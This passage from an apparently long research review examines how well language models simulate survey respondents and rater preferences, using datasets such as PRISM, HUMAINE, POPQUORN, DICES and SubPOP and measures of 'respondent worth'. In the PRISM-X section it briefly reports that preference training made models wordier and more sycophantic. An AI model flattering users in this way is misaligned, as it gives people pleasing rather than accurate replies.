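The labels also make people easier to identify. Four demographic details singled out 0.1 percent of the respondents in the inequality poll, the eight earlier answers singled out 18 percent, and together they singled out 90 percent. A researcher who wants only an estimate for the whole population can leave the demographics out of the prompt with little loss of accuracy, but comparing religious groups would require including each person's religion, which is among the labels the models use worst.

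## Ratings and conversations labelled by who gave them

Some datasets ask people to judge a piece of text, such as an email, a Reddit comment or a chatbot's reply, and store each judgement with the rater's profile. Judging chatbot replies is closer to how people use models than answering a poll is, and developers train models on similar feedback. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats these judgements as stronger evidence of what people want than an identity label, since a model given only a label has to rely on its associations with the group.

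Ratings are harder to interpret than poll answers, because a low rating can be a reaction to a reply's tone or to a refusal.

### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries through Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first completed a survey about their background and use of language models. They described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI and rated the importance of various qualities on a hidden scale of up to 100. Most agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89. Value alignment averaged only 54, and opinions on it varied widely.

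Each participant then had six conversations, two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies to rate at each turn. The researchers told models to use no more than 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings. This produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated replies.

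PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though some imbalance remained. Another 33 studies covered the rest of the world. The full dataset still leans toward white, Western and educated people.

The choice of raters changed the ranking of the models. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. But chance may explain part of these shifts, because random groups of 100 participants also produced very different rankings. Participants chose their own topics, so a model can also do badly in a region because people there asked it harder questions.

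Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from the British and American samples, picked each panel's highest-rated model and measured how well it suited other people. Smaller panels chose poor models more often. In the United States, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the public less well than those chosen by 100 people of both sexes. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the public as a whole well but suited people who were not white less well.

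The most popular model in the American sample won 45 percent of the opening rounds in which it appeared, and the researchers conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. But four equally good models would each win 25 percent, so 45 percent is well above an even share, and it doesn't mean that most people preferred any particular rival.

### Which labels change the ranking

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents a much larger set of comparisons, called HUMAINE. In it, 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States compared 28 models, two at a time. Each participant chose the topic and sent the same messages to both models. The researchers estimated the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, so that a preference common among young people would not be mistaken for a preference of Democrats.

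Model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. In opinion polls, party often divides people most, but conversations on freely chosen topics probably touch on politics less often.

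All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that participants' backgrounds matter. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably, so a shift of one or two places among them means little. A later release has 174,000 votes on 33 models, but some groups still have few votes. When *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) compared ethnic groups on 15 of the models, one group had 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models.

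### Preferences that the replies can't reveal

Raters can only choose among the replies they see. If someone who is grieving would like a religious reply and all four candidates are secular, their choice won't reveal that preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday prompts with replies selected to express different values. In every country, people's choices fell on both sides of each axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The English replies of 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expression corner, which contained only 41 percent of people's scores.

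When the researchers sampled four replies from one model, at least one expressed traditional values on only 15 percent of prompts. Asking the model to write four replies at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60 percent. The researchers also used PRISM's prompts to train models toward particular values. Training barely changed the models when it used PRISM's original replies, but with the more diverse replies, the trained models beat the models they started from about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so this experiment tests how the set of replies affects training but gives little evidence of how well a model would learn real people's tastes.

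Zhang and colleagues used the more diverse replies to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds are in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different groups chose among the same replies. But the participants were paid annotators, and only 2,215 of them belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

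*PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset covering several countries, has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has 53,988 for India and 32,648 for Brazil, even excluding the prompts its creators wrote.

### POPQUORN and DICES

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, built POPQUORN from 45,000 annotations by 1,484 Americans, recruited to match the population by sex, age and race. Different participants worked on four tasks:

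- 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were.
- 506 people rated how polite emails were.
- 257 people rewrote emails to make them more polite.
- 459 people answered questions about a passage.

Both rating tasks used a five-point scale. Black participants rated the same comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian participants did, but they also rated the same emails 0.19 points more polite, so they were not simply harsher judges. Men and women did not differ detectably on offensiveness. On the reading task, people with graduate degrees answered more accurately than people with only a high school education, so group differences in such a dataset do not always reflect opinion.

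Hispanic participants gave the lowest offensiveness ratings, 0.41 points below Asian participants and 0.59 below Black participants. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) reports that Hispanic participants gave 1.9 percent of these ratings. At 50 comments per person, that is about five people. The regression allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters, so it treated about 250 ratings from these few people as independent.

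*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) did account for differences between individual raters and found that men rated model replies 18 percent less toxic than women did. The effect of gender may therefore depend on the material being rated.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of the safety of chatbot replies. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and raters judged its last reply for harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. One set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India, and is also included in SimBench. In the other set, 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation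 the same answer.

The company's safety experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 34 percent of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases, the expert considered the reply unsafe and the majority considered it safe. Comparisons between groups were less clear. Latino raters agreed with one another most by one measure, and white raters did by two others.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found strong effects when it combined labels, such as race with gender, or race with the severity of the content. But in the smaller set, splitting the 104 remaining raters into five racial groups and two genders leaves about ten people per combination. Each person rated 350 conversations, which gives a good measure of that person, but ten people are still a small sample of their group.

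### How much of a rating the label explains

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated how much of the variation in ratings comes from the text and how much from the rater's recorded traits. The table shows four of their ten datasets.

| Ratings | Rater's traits (%) | Text (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 1.4 | 44.0 | 54.6 |
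| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 2.9 | 29.0 | 68.1 |
| Irony | 9.1 | 19.8 | 71.1 |
| Toxicity | 10.6 | 24.3 | 65.1 |

Traits explained less than 10 percent of the variation in nine of the ten datasets. By comparison, traits explained 71.9 percent of the variation in Americans' votes for president in 2012, although those traits included political attitudes as well as demographics.

An invented example shows what a small share means. Two groups of ten people rate how offensive one comment is, from 1 to 5.

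| Rating | Raters in group A | Raters in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Variance | 1.20 | 1.44 |

The overall average is 3.2, and each group's average is 0.2 away from it, so the variance between groups is 0.2², or 0.04. The variance within groups is the average of 1.20 and 1.44, or 1.32. The label therefore explains 0.04/(0.04 + 1.32), or 2.9 percent, of the total variance.

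Guessing 3.2 for everyone gives a typical error of √1.36, or 1.17 points. Guessing the average of each person's group reduces it to √1.32, or 1.15 points. No model could do better from the label alone, because the remaining variation is between people with the same label.

A model can easily do worse by exaggerating the gap between the groups. If it doubled the gap by guessing 2.8 and 3.6, its typical error would return to 1.17, the same as if it ignored the label. With any larger gap, its guesses would be worse than if it ignored the label. Survey simulations have often exaggerated group differences by more than this. In tests by Chen and colleagues, political views explained 60 to 69 percent of the simulated variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with about 10 percent among real people.

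The limit applies to predicting individuals' ratings, and a label that is nearly useless for that can still matter for a group's answer distribution. Half of group B gave the comment a 4 or 5, compared with 30 percent of group A, and a company deciding which comments to remove might care about that difference.

Personal traits could explain more of the variation in ratings than Hu and Collier's figures suggest. Their regression assumes that a trait shifts ratings by the same amount for every text, so it would miss, for example, religious people objecting only to jokes about religion. More detailed profiles can also explain more. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news, the news item alone explained 13.1 percent of the variation in how strongly people reacted. Adding the readers' profiles raised this to 28.6 percent.

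### When more attributes lower agreement

Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested whether adding more labels to the prompt helps models predict a rater's responses. They tried every combination of the recorded attributes on five tasks, with eight attributes for toxicity, nine for sentiment, seven for identifying emotions, and five each for POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings. They asked five open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters how a person with those attributes would respond, then compared the answers with those of real people. The table shows agreement on toxicity, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

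| Model | No attributes | Best combination | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.230 | 0.271 (importance of religion) | 0.231 |
| Llama | 0.275 | 0.299 (LGBTQ status, race) | 0.258 |
| Qwen | 0.157 | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion) | 0.240 |
| Mistral | 0.276 | 0.323 (LGBTQ status, politics) | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek | 0.100 | None beat the baseline | 0.072 |

Agreement usually peaked with at most three attributes. Exceptions included DeepSeek on sentiment, which did best with five, and Llama on emotions, which gained slightly from sets of four or five. The full set of eight was never the best choice, but Qwen did much better with all eight than with none. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes. Adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

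Eight attributes can form 28 pairs but only one full set, so the best pair is more likely than the full set to score well by luck. Luck can't be the whole explanation for the better scores of smaller sets, because there are more sets of four (70) than of any other size, yet scores peaked with fewer than four attributes.

The attributes that best explained people's ratings did not reliably help the models. Larger models may also do better with long profiles. In the digital-twin studies, adding demographics to a person's earlier answers did little to improve predictions about individuals either.

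Another option is to train a model on a person's own ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second received a description of the participant in its prompt. The third had been trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the fourth had also been trained to adapt to each participant's ratings.

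Participants preferred both specially trained models to the other two, but the individually adapted model was only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's ratings. Adding a summary of the person's past preferences to the demographics in the prompt made little difference. PRISM's six or so conversations per person may be too few to learn individual tastes. The training also made the models wordier and more sycophantic, so they partly learned a taste that many participants shared.

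Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same overall order as the real participants, but they predicted individual choices much less accurately than people's own repeated judgements did.

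## Training on survey data and testing on new polls

Most of the models described so far learned about groups only from text their developers had collected. Researchers can also train a model directly on survey results, pairing each group's label with that group's answers. A fair test of such a model uses questions it did not train on, preferably from polls conducted after its training ended.

### SubPOP

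Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP for this kind of training. It has 3,229 training questions from 53 Pew polls, none of which is in OpinionQA. For each question, the researchers calculated the weighted answer distributions of 22 groups, such as Democrats, Hindus and people with incomes below $30,000. This gave about 70,000 group-question pairs.

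One test of the trained models used the 500 contentious OpinionQA questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used with the same 22 groups. Another used 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which Pew does not run, to check that the models had not merely learned Pew's style.

During training, the model reads a group label, a question and its lettered options. The training adjusts the model's option probabilities toward the group's real answers by reducing a loss, the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

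L(θ) = average over q and g of Σ p(a) × log [p(a) / m(a)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, q for a question and g for a group. The sum runs over the answer options a, and the average runs over every pair of a group and a question. The share of the group that chose an option is p(a), and the model's probability for it is m(a). The logarithm is positive when the model gives an option too little probability and negative when it gives too much. Multiplying by p(a) makes popular options count more. The sum is zero only when the two distributions match.

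Suppose a group splits 60/40 on a question. With natural logarithms, a model that answers 50/50 has a loss of 0.02, one that answers 90/10 has a loss of 0.31, and one that answers 99/1 has a loss of 1.18. The loss rises steeply when a model assigns almost no probability to an answer that many people give, as post-trained models typically do.

The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers. To estimate sampling noise, the researchers repeatedly resampled each group's respondents and measured how far the new distributions were from the original.

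| Responder | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted only | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted only | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Sampling noise | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Llama-2-7B was hardly better than a uniform responder before training on survey data, but afterwards it beat a model ten times its size that had not had this training. Training closed about 41 percent of the gap between Llama-3-70B's OpinionQA score and the sampling noise, so well over half of the avoidable error remained.

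Much of the benefit came from training on each group's whole distribution of answers. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on only each group's most common answer, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than with no training. The chat version started at 0.308, far worse than a uniform distribution, because it put most of its probability on one answer letter. Training reduced its distance to 0.109, but on the GSS its distance was still larger than the trained base model's (0.148 against 0.121).

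More data would probably help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from training on all of it. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to go from 0.096 to 0.07.

### Groups that were not in the training data

SubPOP's training groups include no age bands and only two of the six education levels in OpinionQA. Suh and colleagues therefore tested Llama-2-7B on 23 groups whose labels were not used in training. They measured how much training closed the gap between the untrained model's distance and the sampling noise. For adults under 30, the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096. The sampling noise was 0.023, so training closed 55 percent of the gap. The average was 43 percent for the new groups and 47 percent for the 22 training groups. The smallest gains were for people of "other" races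 (28 percent) and Orthodox Christians (30 percent).

The researchers tested whether the model was using the labels or just giving more realistic answers in general. They compared each group's real answers with the model's answers under a different group's label. The more two groups of people differ in education, the more their answers differ. The trained model's answers followed this pattern, including for education levels it had not trained on, but the untrained model's did not. So the label affected the answers in roughly the right way, though this test does not separately score the size of the differences.

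Only the groups' labels were new. The training data already included a 70-year-old Republican's answers under "Republican", and a model can easily generalize from "conservative" to "very conservative". The study also doesn't compare its results with the survey average, a baseline that untrained models often fail to beat.

### Knowledge of groups and default views

SubPOP never mentions age, so the results for age suggest that Llama-2-7B already had some usable information about how age relates to opinion, which prompting alone had not brought out. A model that does badly with a persona prompt may therefore contain more information about the group than its score indicates.

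A good score on groups and surveys in the training data is weaker evidence of what the model had learned before that training. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) presents a much smaller kind of model that learns from a network linking people to the answers they chose. On OpinionQA and two other datasets, it matched or beat the strongest language models in the study, including ones trained on survey data. The survey records evidently hold much of the information needed to predict people's answers.

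None of this shows what a model answers when the prompt names no group. SubPOP's loss compares the model's answers for each named group, such as Democrats or Republicans, with that group's actual answers, and has no term for the question asked on its own. Two models could therefore reach the same loss even if one leans Democratic by default and the other Republican. Measuring default answers after training would not reveal the original model's defaults either, because Liu, Xu and colleagues found that training on survey answers can shift them a lot.

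### Whether training restores the spread of answers

Studies disagree about how training on individual people's answers affects the spread of a model's answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries, using 15 questions for training and six for testing. Each prompt described one respondent's age, sex, country, religion and broad values. Training a version of the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 with direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the share of correct predictions from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, but reduced the standard deviation of its answers from 64 to 50 percent of the human figure. The standard deviation was 11 percent of the human figure for Nigeria and 70 to 87 percent for the Western countries.

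Asking for a single best guess rewards some loss of spread, as it did in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Always giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2 percent of the time, with no spread at all. But the model also gave its guesses very high probabilities. When Ziaei had it draw answers at random from its own probabilities, only 3.7 percent changed.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with four small post-trained models. They measured spread by the chance that two answers drawn from the same distribution match, C = Σ p². For a 60/40 split, C is 0.52, and for 90/10 it is 0.82. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models typically had a C 1.6 to 2.9 times the human one. After supervised fine-tuning on enough answers from the GSS, the American National Election Studies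 or the World Values Survey, the typical ratio was close to 1 for all four.

They also proved that the difference between the model's C and people's is at most the square root of the KL divergence that SubPOP uses as its loss. If that divergence falls to 0.01, the two values of C differ by at most 0.1. This helps explain why SubPOP's training repaired the chat model. But a model can have the right spread and still give the wrong answers. For example, a model that answers 40/60 where people split 60/40 has the same C as they do.

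The training method may account for part of the disagreement. In Ziaei's experiments with the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised fine-tuning reduced the ratio of model spread to human spread by 0.05 and DPO reduced it by 0.11. Six test questions are too few to say how general either result is.

### Predicting how a group departs from its country

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, November 2026) describes a model trained on more than 12 million published group distributions from about 40 European countries. Imam founded Bineric AI, which sells a simulation platform based on the model. The company has not released the model, and Imam does not name the source surveys, so nobody else can reproduce the results exactly.

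The model receives a question, a group and a reference distribution, usually the national result for that question. It predicts how the group's answers differ from the reference. For example, if 50 percent of a country agrees with a statement, the model only has to estimate how far above or below 50 percent agreement is among women over 65.

The main baseline was a simple statistical model that adds each group's typical past departure to the national result. If older women usually "agree" 4 points more than the country does, and 50 percent of the country agrees with a new statement, the baseline predicts 54 percent for older women, whatever the statement is about. A language model can do better only by using the content of the statement.

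Imam tested the models on 400 group results from recent opinion surveys, which contained 382 departures larger than sampling noise. Imam's language model predicted the direction correctly 84.3 percent of the time and the statistical model 76.8 percent. Two Claude Opus models given the same input got between 79 and 83 percent, a statistical tie with Imam's language model. Predicting no departure earned half a point, which affected the Claude models most because they answered in whole percentages and left many results unchanged. When they did predict a departure, they were right about as often as Imam's language model.

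The improvement in accuracy was smaller. On 278 questions that Imam had held back from training, the average total variation distance was 0.045 for the language model, 0.051 for the statistical model and 0.056 for the national result alone. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the national result. Imam also applied the model to a planned metro closure. The model predicted that 11.8 percent of riders would change their behavior when it was given a conventional estimate of how riders respond to delays, and 45 percent without that estimate.

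The model did worse on less familiar material. In a sample of 1,000 group results on new questions, its distance was 0.047, compared with 0.037 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.033 for Claude Opus 5.5. It was less accurate than the national result on three surveys outside the main training families, which covered social attitudes, public transport and migration. Imam proposes testing the model on some of a new survey's questions first and using the reference instead if the model doesn't help.

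### Accuracy measured in respondents

Distances such as 0.045 are hard to interpret, so *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* measures accuracy in respondents instead. A model's worth is

r = V/G

where V is the variance of one person's answer and G is the model's squared error, each summed over the options and averaged over questions. On one question, V = Σ p(1 − p), where p is the share choosing each option. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, so a model with error G is as accurate as V/G people.

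On a question that splits 60/40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. A model that answers 70/30 misses each option by 10 points, so G is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. Its worth is 0.48/0.02, or 24 respondents. A model that missed by 5 points would be worth 96 respondents, and one that missed by 20 points would be worth 6.

Because the errors are squared before averaging, a few large misses can make up most of the average. A model that missed one such question by 2 points and another by 14 would also be worth 24 overall, although it would be worth 600 on the first question alone and 12 on the second. The best model in the study was worth more than its overall figure on about three-quarters of the questions, but the tenth of questions with its largest errors accounted for half of its squared error.

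The researchers asked 16 models from six developers to estimate answers to 961 questions from seven older survey programmes. Most of the models stated their estimates as distributions. The least accurate model, the small open-weight OLMo-3-7B, did as well as a sample of 6 respondents, and the most accurate, Claude Fable 5.2, did as well as a sample of 23. Giving every answer option an equal share was as accurate as a sample of 4. Using another population's real answer to the same question was as accurate as a sample of 10, which was better than any of the five open-weight models.

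Even Claude Fable 5.2 was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on the African, Latin American and global surveys. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) suggests this unevenness may last. Across 85 models built with increasing amounts of computing power, simulated opinions improved with scale, but less reliably for populations with little presence in English web text.

An earlier measure is the number of simulated answers a researcher can safely use. A thousand simulated answers give a narrow confidence interval, but if the model is biased, the interval is centred on the wrong figure. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use questions with known results to find the largest number of simulated answers whose intervals still usually contain the truth. They then divide that number by a factor that allows for the extra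 width of their intervals. By this measure, GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 respondents on a set of OpinionQA questions, and all eight of their models were equivalent to about 20 or fewer at predicting how schoolchildren would do on mathematics questions. The two measures rank models similarly, but their absolute figures depend on technical choices, so a score of 58 on this measure can't be compared directly with 49 on the other.

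### Contamination and polls run after training

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the 21 GSS questions and 13 to 79 on the other six programmes. On a 60/40 question, a worth of 345 means missing by less than 3 points. The GSS is among the most widely cited surveys in the world, so the model may have learned its published results in training. Familiarity with Americans doesn't fully explain the result, because OpinionQA is also American and the model was worth only 79 there. With only 21 questions, though, a model could avoid large misses partly by luck.

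Asking a model whether it remembers a survey cannot establish whether the survey was in its training data. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* repeatedly asked three models for the published 2022 GSS results, telling them to answer only if they truly recalled the figures. Every time, the models replied that they did not. A model may still have absorbed the figures, or the individual records behind them, without being able to report it.

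Contamination takes a different form in personality tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall questionnaire statements, identify how the tests are scored and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. A model that can identify which trait a statement measures can produce a consistent personality profile without any stable tendency to behave that way.

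The surest protection against memorized results is to use polls conducted after the model's training. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* tests the same 16 models on 250 questions from polls in nine countries, all begun between October 1 and November 6, 2026. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these questions, and their ranking was almost identical to the one from the older surveys, with a correlation of 0.98. Memorized results therefore can't explain why some models do better than others.

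Most of the new polls came from the United States and western Europe, where every model does better, so the higher figures do not mean that contamination is harmless or that new questions are easier. A fairer comparison for Claude Fable 5.2 uses only American questions, although these still differ. Its worth is 54 on the new ones, against 79 on OpinionQA and 345 on the GSS.

A new poll can also repeat old questions. Among 246 questions from a weekly American poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, the best model was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared in several weekly reports and 28 on those that appeared once. For 44 recurring questions, the previous result alone was worth 286 respondents. A model trained on last year's presidential approval ratings needs little else to estimate this year's. In the set of 250, leaving out such tracking questions lowered the best model's worth only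 from 49 to 48 respondents.

### What the overall result adds for groups

The weekly poll also reports results for 20 groups, defined by traits such as age, race, party and 2024 vote. When asked about a group directly, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a poll of 27 members of that group. Using the real overall result as the guess for every group was as accurate as polling 15 members. When the prompt included that overall result, the model was as accurate as a poll of 163 members.

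Most of the improvement comes from errors that cancel. Suppose a model estimates that 45 percent of the public and 55 percent of Democrats support a policy, and a poll finds that 50 percent of the public does. Adding the model's 10-point gap to the real figure gives 60 percent for Democrats. If the model was 5 points too low for both, this estimate is exactly right. For two errors of equal average size with a correlation of ρ, the correction multiplies the model's worth by

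1 / (2(1 − ρ))

which is 2.5 when ρ is 0.8. The models' errors for groups and for the public had correlations between 0.68 and 0.89. This arithmetic alone raised Claude Fable 5.2's worth from 27 to 116, and putting the overall result in the prompt raised it further.

All 11 GPT and Claude models beat the overall survey result when the prompt included it, which qualifies the finding that models do worse than the survey average. In a separate test on party groups, the three smallest open-weight models did not beat the overall result even when given it. The overall result is hard to beat when groups barely differ. For broad groups such as men and women, it was worth 179 respondents, compared with 34 for the best model that was not given it.

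*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found similar cancellation between countries, using six models and 60 GlobalOpinionQA questions across 12 countries. The models shared 58 percent of their error variance, and about two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country. Zerhoudi measured this constant error in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which cut their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting the errors for unrelated questions made the estimates worse.

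### Errors that models share

Averaging several models can improve on a single model worth 23 respondents, but the gain depends on how correlated their errors are. Two models with equally large errors and an error correlation of ρ are together worth 2/(1 + ρ) times as many respondents as one. Uncorrelated errors double the number, but a correlation of 0.8 raises it by only 11 percent, for example from 20 respondents to about 22.

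In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, the best weighted average of 16 models was worth 24.8 respondents, against 23.2 for Claude Fable 5.2 alone. Together, the models would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. On the new polls, the average was worth 50 and the best model 49. Adding a second model typically improved on the stronger one by 2.7 percent, barely more than the gain from asking the same model twice. The researchers then froze their procedure and repeated the test with the GPT and Claude models on two later weekly reports, where the combined models were worth 34 respondents and the best one 33.

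Agreement between models is poor evidence that their estimates are accurate. The two strongest models' estimates were much closer to each other than to the real results. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

Disagreement among the models is more informative. Zerhoudi found that it predicted which estimated differences between countries were off by more than 10 points, and that it predicted these errors better than errors in estimates for a single country. But after removing the fifth of comparisons on which the models disagreed most, 55 percent of the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict were still off by more than 10 points.

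Adding real answers from the same survey helps much more than adding models. On the weekly poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents alone and 33 combined with 12 other models. It was worth 38 or 39 when its prompt included real results for three other questions from the same survey, and about 50 when it included half of the survey. Suh and colleagues had found little benefit from showing older models five real examples, so the ability to use such results may be fairly new. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning the peculiarities of one poll's sample, which would not bring the estimate closer to the public's true opinion.

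A researcher can also combine a model with a small poll. If n people answer and the model is worth r, the best simple average is

(n × poll result + r × model estimate) / (n + r)

Suppose 60 percent of 50 respondents support a policy, and a model whose estimate is worth 31 respondents puts support at 50 percent. The combined estimate is 56 percent, and on average such estimates are as accurate as a poll of 81 people. The calculation requires an estimate of r from similar questions. Even when r came from other surveys, the combined estimate was more accurate than the poll alone in all 128 combinations of model and survey tested.

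## When answers can be read as a population

A model's simulated answers can be as informative as those of 23 respondents without representing 23 separate people. With 23 real respondents, a pollster could check whether those who worry about AI also expect it to eliminate jobs. Simulated answers may or may not allow this check, depending on how the researcher produced them. The phrase "a population of models" can mean any of the following.

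| Set of answers | What one draw is | What the set can show |
|---|---|---|
| One model asked the same question many times | One run of the same prompt | How much the model's answer varies |
| One model given many personas | One persona, plus the randomness of one run | How the model's answers change with the person described |
| Different models, or altered copies of one model | One model or one copy | Whether a result holds across those models or copies |

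If a model is asked each question separately many times, its answers can't be grouped into respondents, because nothing connects run 12 on the first question with run 12 on the second. A persona connects the answers because the same description comes before every question. Researchers have to test whether those answers are related in the way a real person's opinions are.

### Why matching each question is not enough

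The marginal distribution of a question is the spread of answers to it, and the joint distribution of several questions is how often people give each combination of answers. Suppose three populations of 100 people each split 50/50 on each of two yes/no questions.

| Population | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers always agree | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
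| Answers are unrelated | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Answers are always opposite | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −1 |

A campaign looking for people who support both policies would find 50, 25 or none, depending on the row. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, use the top and bottom rows to show that two populations can have the same distribution of answers to every question even if no completed questionnaire appears in both. OpinionQA's consistency score would not detect this difference, because it only checks whether a model stays closest to the same group across topics.

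*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares correlations between answers using 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including women, liberals, Germans and people from the Middle East. Phi-3-mini answered each question 500 times for each group, either with a persona prompt or as OpinionGPT, a version of the model trained on Reddit posts. OpinionGPT's marginal distributions were closer to the real ones for eight of the ten groups.

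The researchers then averaged each group's answers to every question. For each pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the averages across the ten groups, leaving out 18 questions whose options have no order. The table compares these correlations with those in the human data.

| Source of the answers | Match in pattern (1 is perfect) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the real respondents | 0.999 | 0.006 |
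| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Real averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |

Persona prompts came slightly closer to the human pattern, although OpinionGPT had the smaller typical error. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompts reached 0.240 and OpinionGPT fell to −0.018. OpinionGPT therefore did better on single questions but not on the relationships between them.

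These correlations are between group averages, so they can't show whether the same person holds two views. Religious countries could be more trusting than secular ones even if religious people were less trusting than nonreligious people within every country. The 0.999 shows that the survey measured the group averages precisely, but ten groups are very few from which to work out how 175 questions are related. The study also tested only one small model.

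### Training on whole questionnaires

Huang and colleagues tried to match both the marginal and the joint distributions of answers. They trained one copy of a language model on single answers, to learn how common each option is. They trained another on complete questionnaires, with the questions in random order, to learn which answers the same person tends to give together. For each respondent, the questionnaire model generates 16 candidate sets of answers. An algorithm then adjusts how often each candidate is used until the share choosing each option matches the single-answer model's estimate.

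Suppose the questionnaire model produces "yes" to both of two questions 40 percent of the time, "no" to both 40 percent, and each mixed pattern 10 percent. The single-answer model estimates that 60 percent of people say "yes" to each question. Reweighting to match these estimates raises "yes" to both to about 50 percent, lowers "no" to both to about 30 percent, and leaves each mixed pattern near 10 percent. Drawing the two answers separately would also give 60 percent "yes" on each question, but it would put 24 percent of people in each mixed pattern.

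The researchers tested the method on a values questionnaire from the European Social Survey and a questionnaire about teachers' confidence in their work. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on values its training had not covered. The first two columns of figures are Jensen-Shannon divergences, and figures can be compared only within a column.

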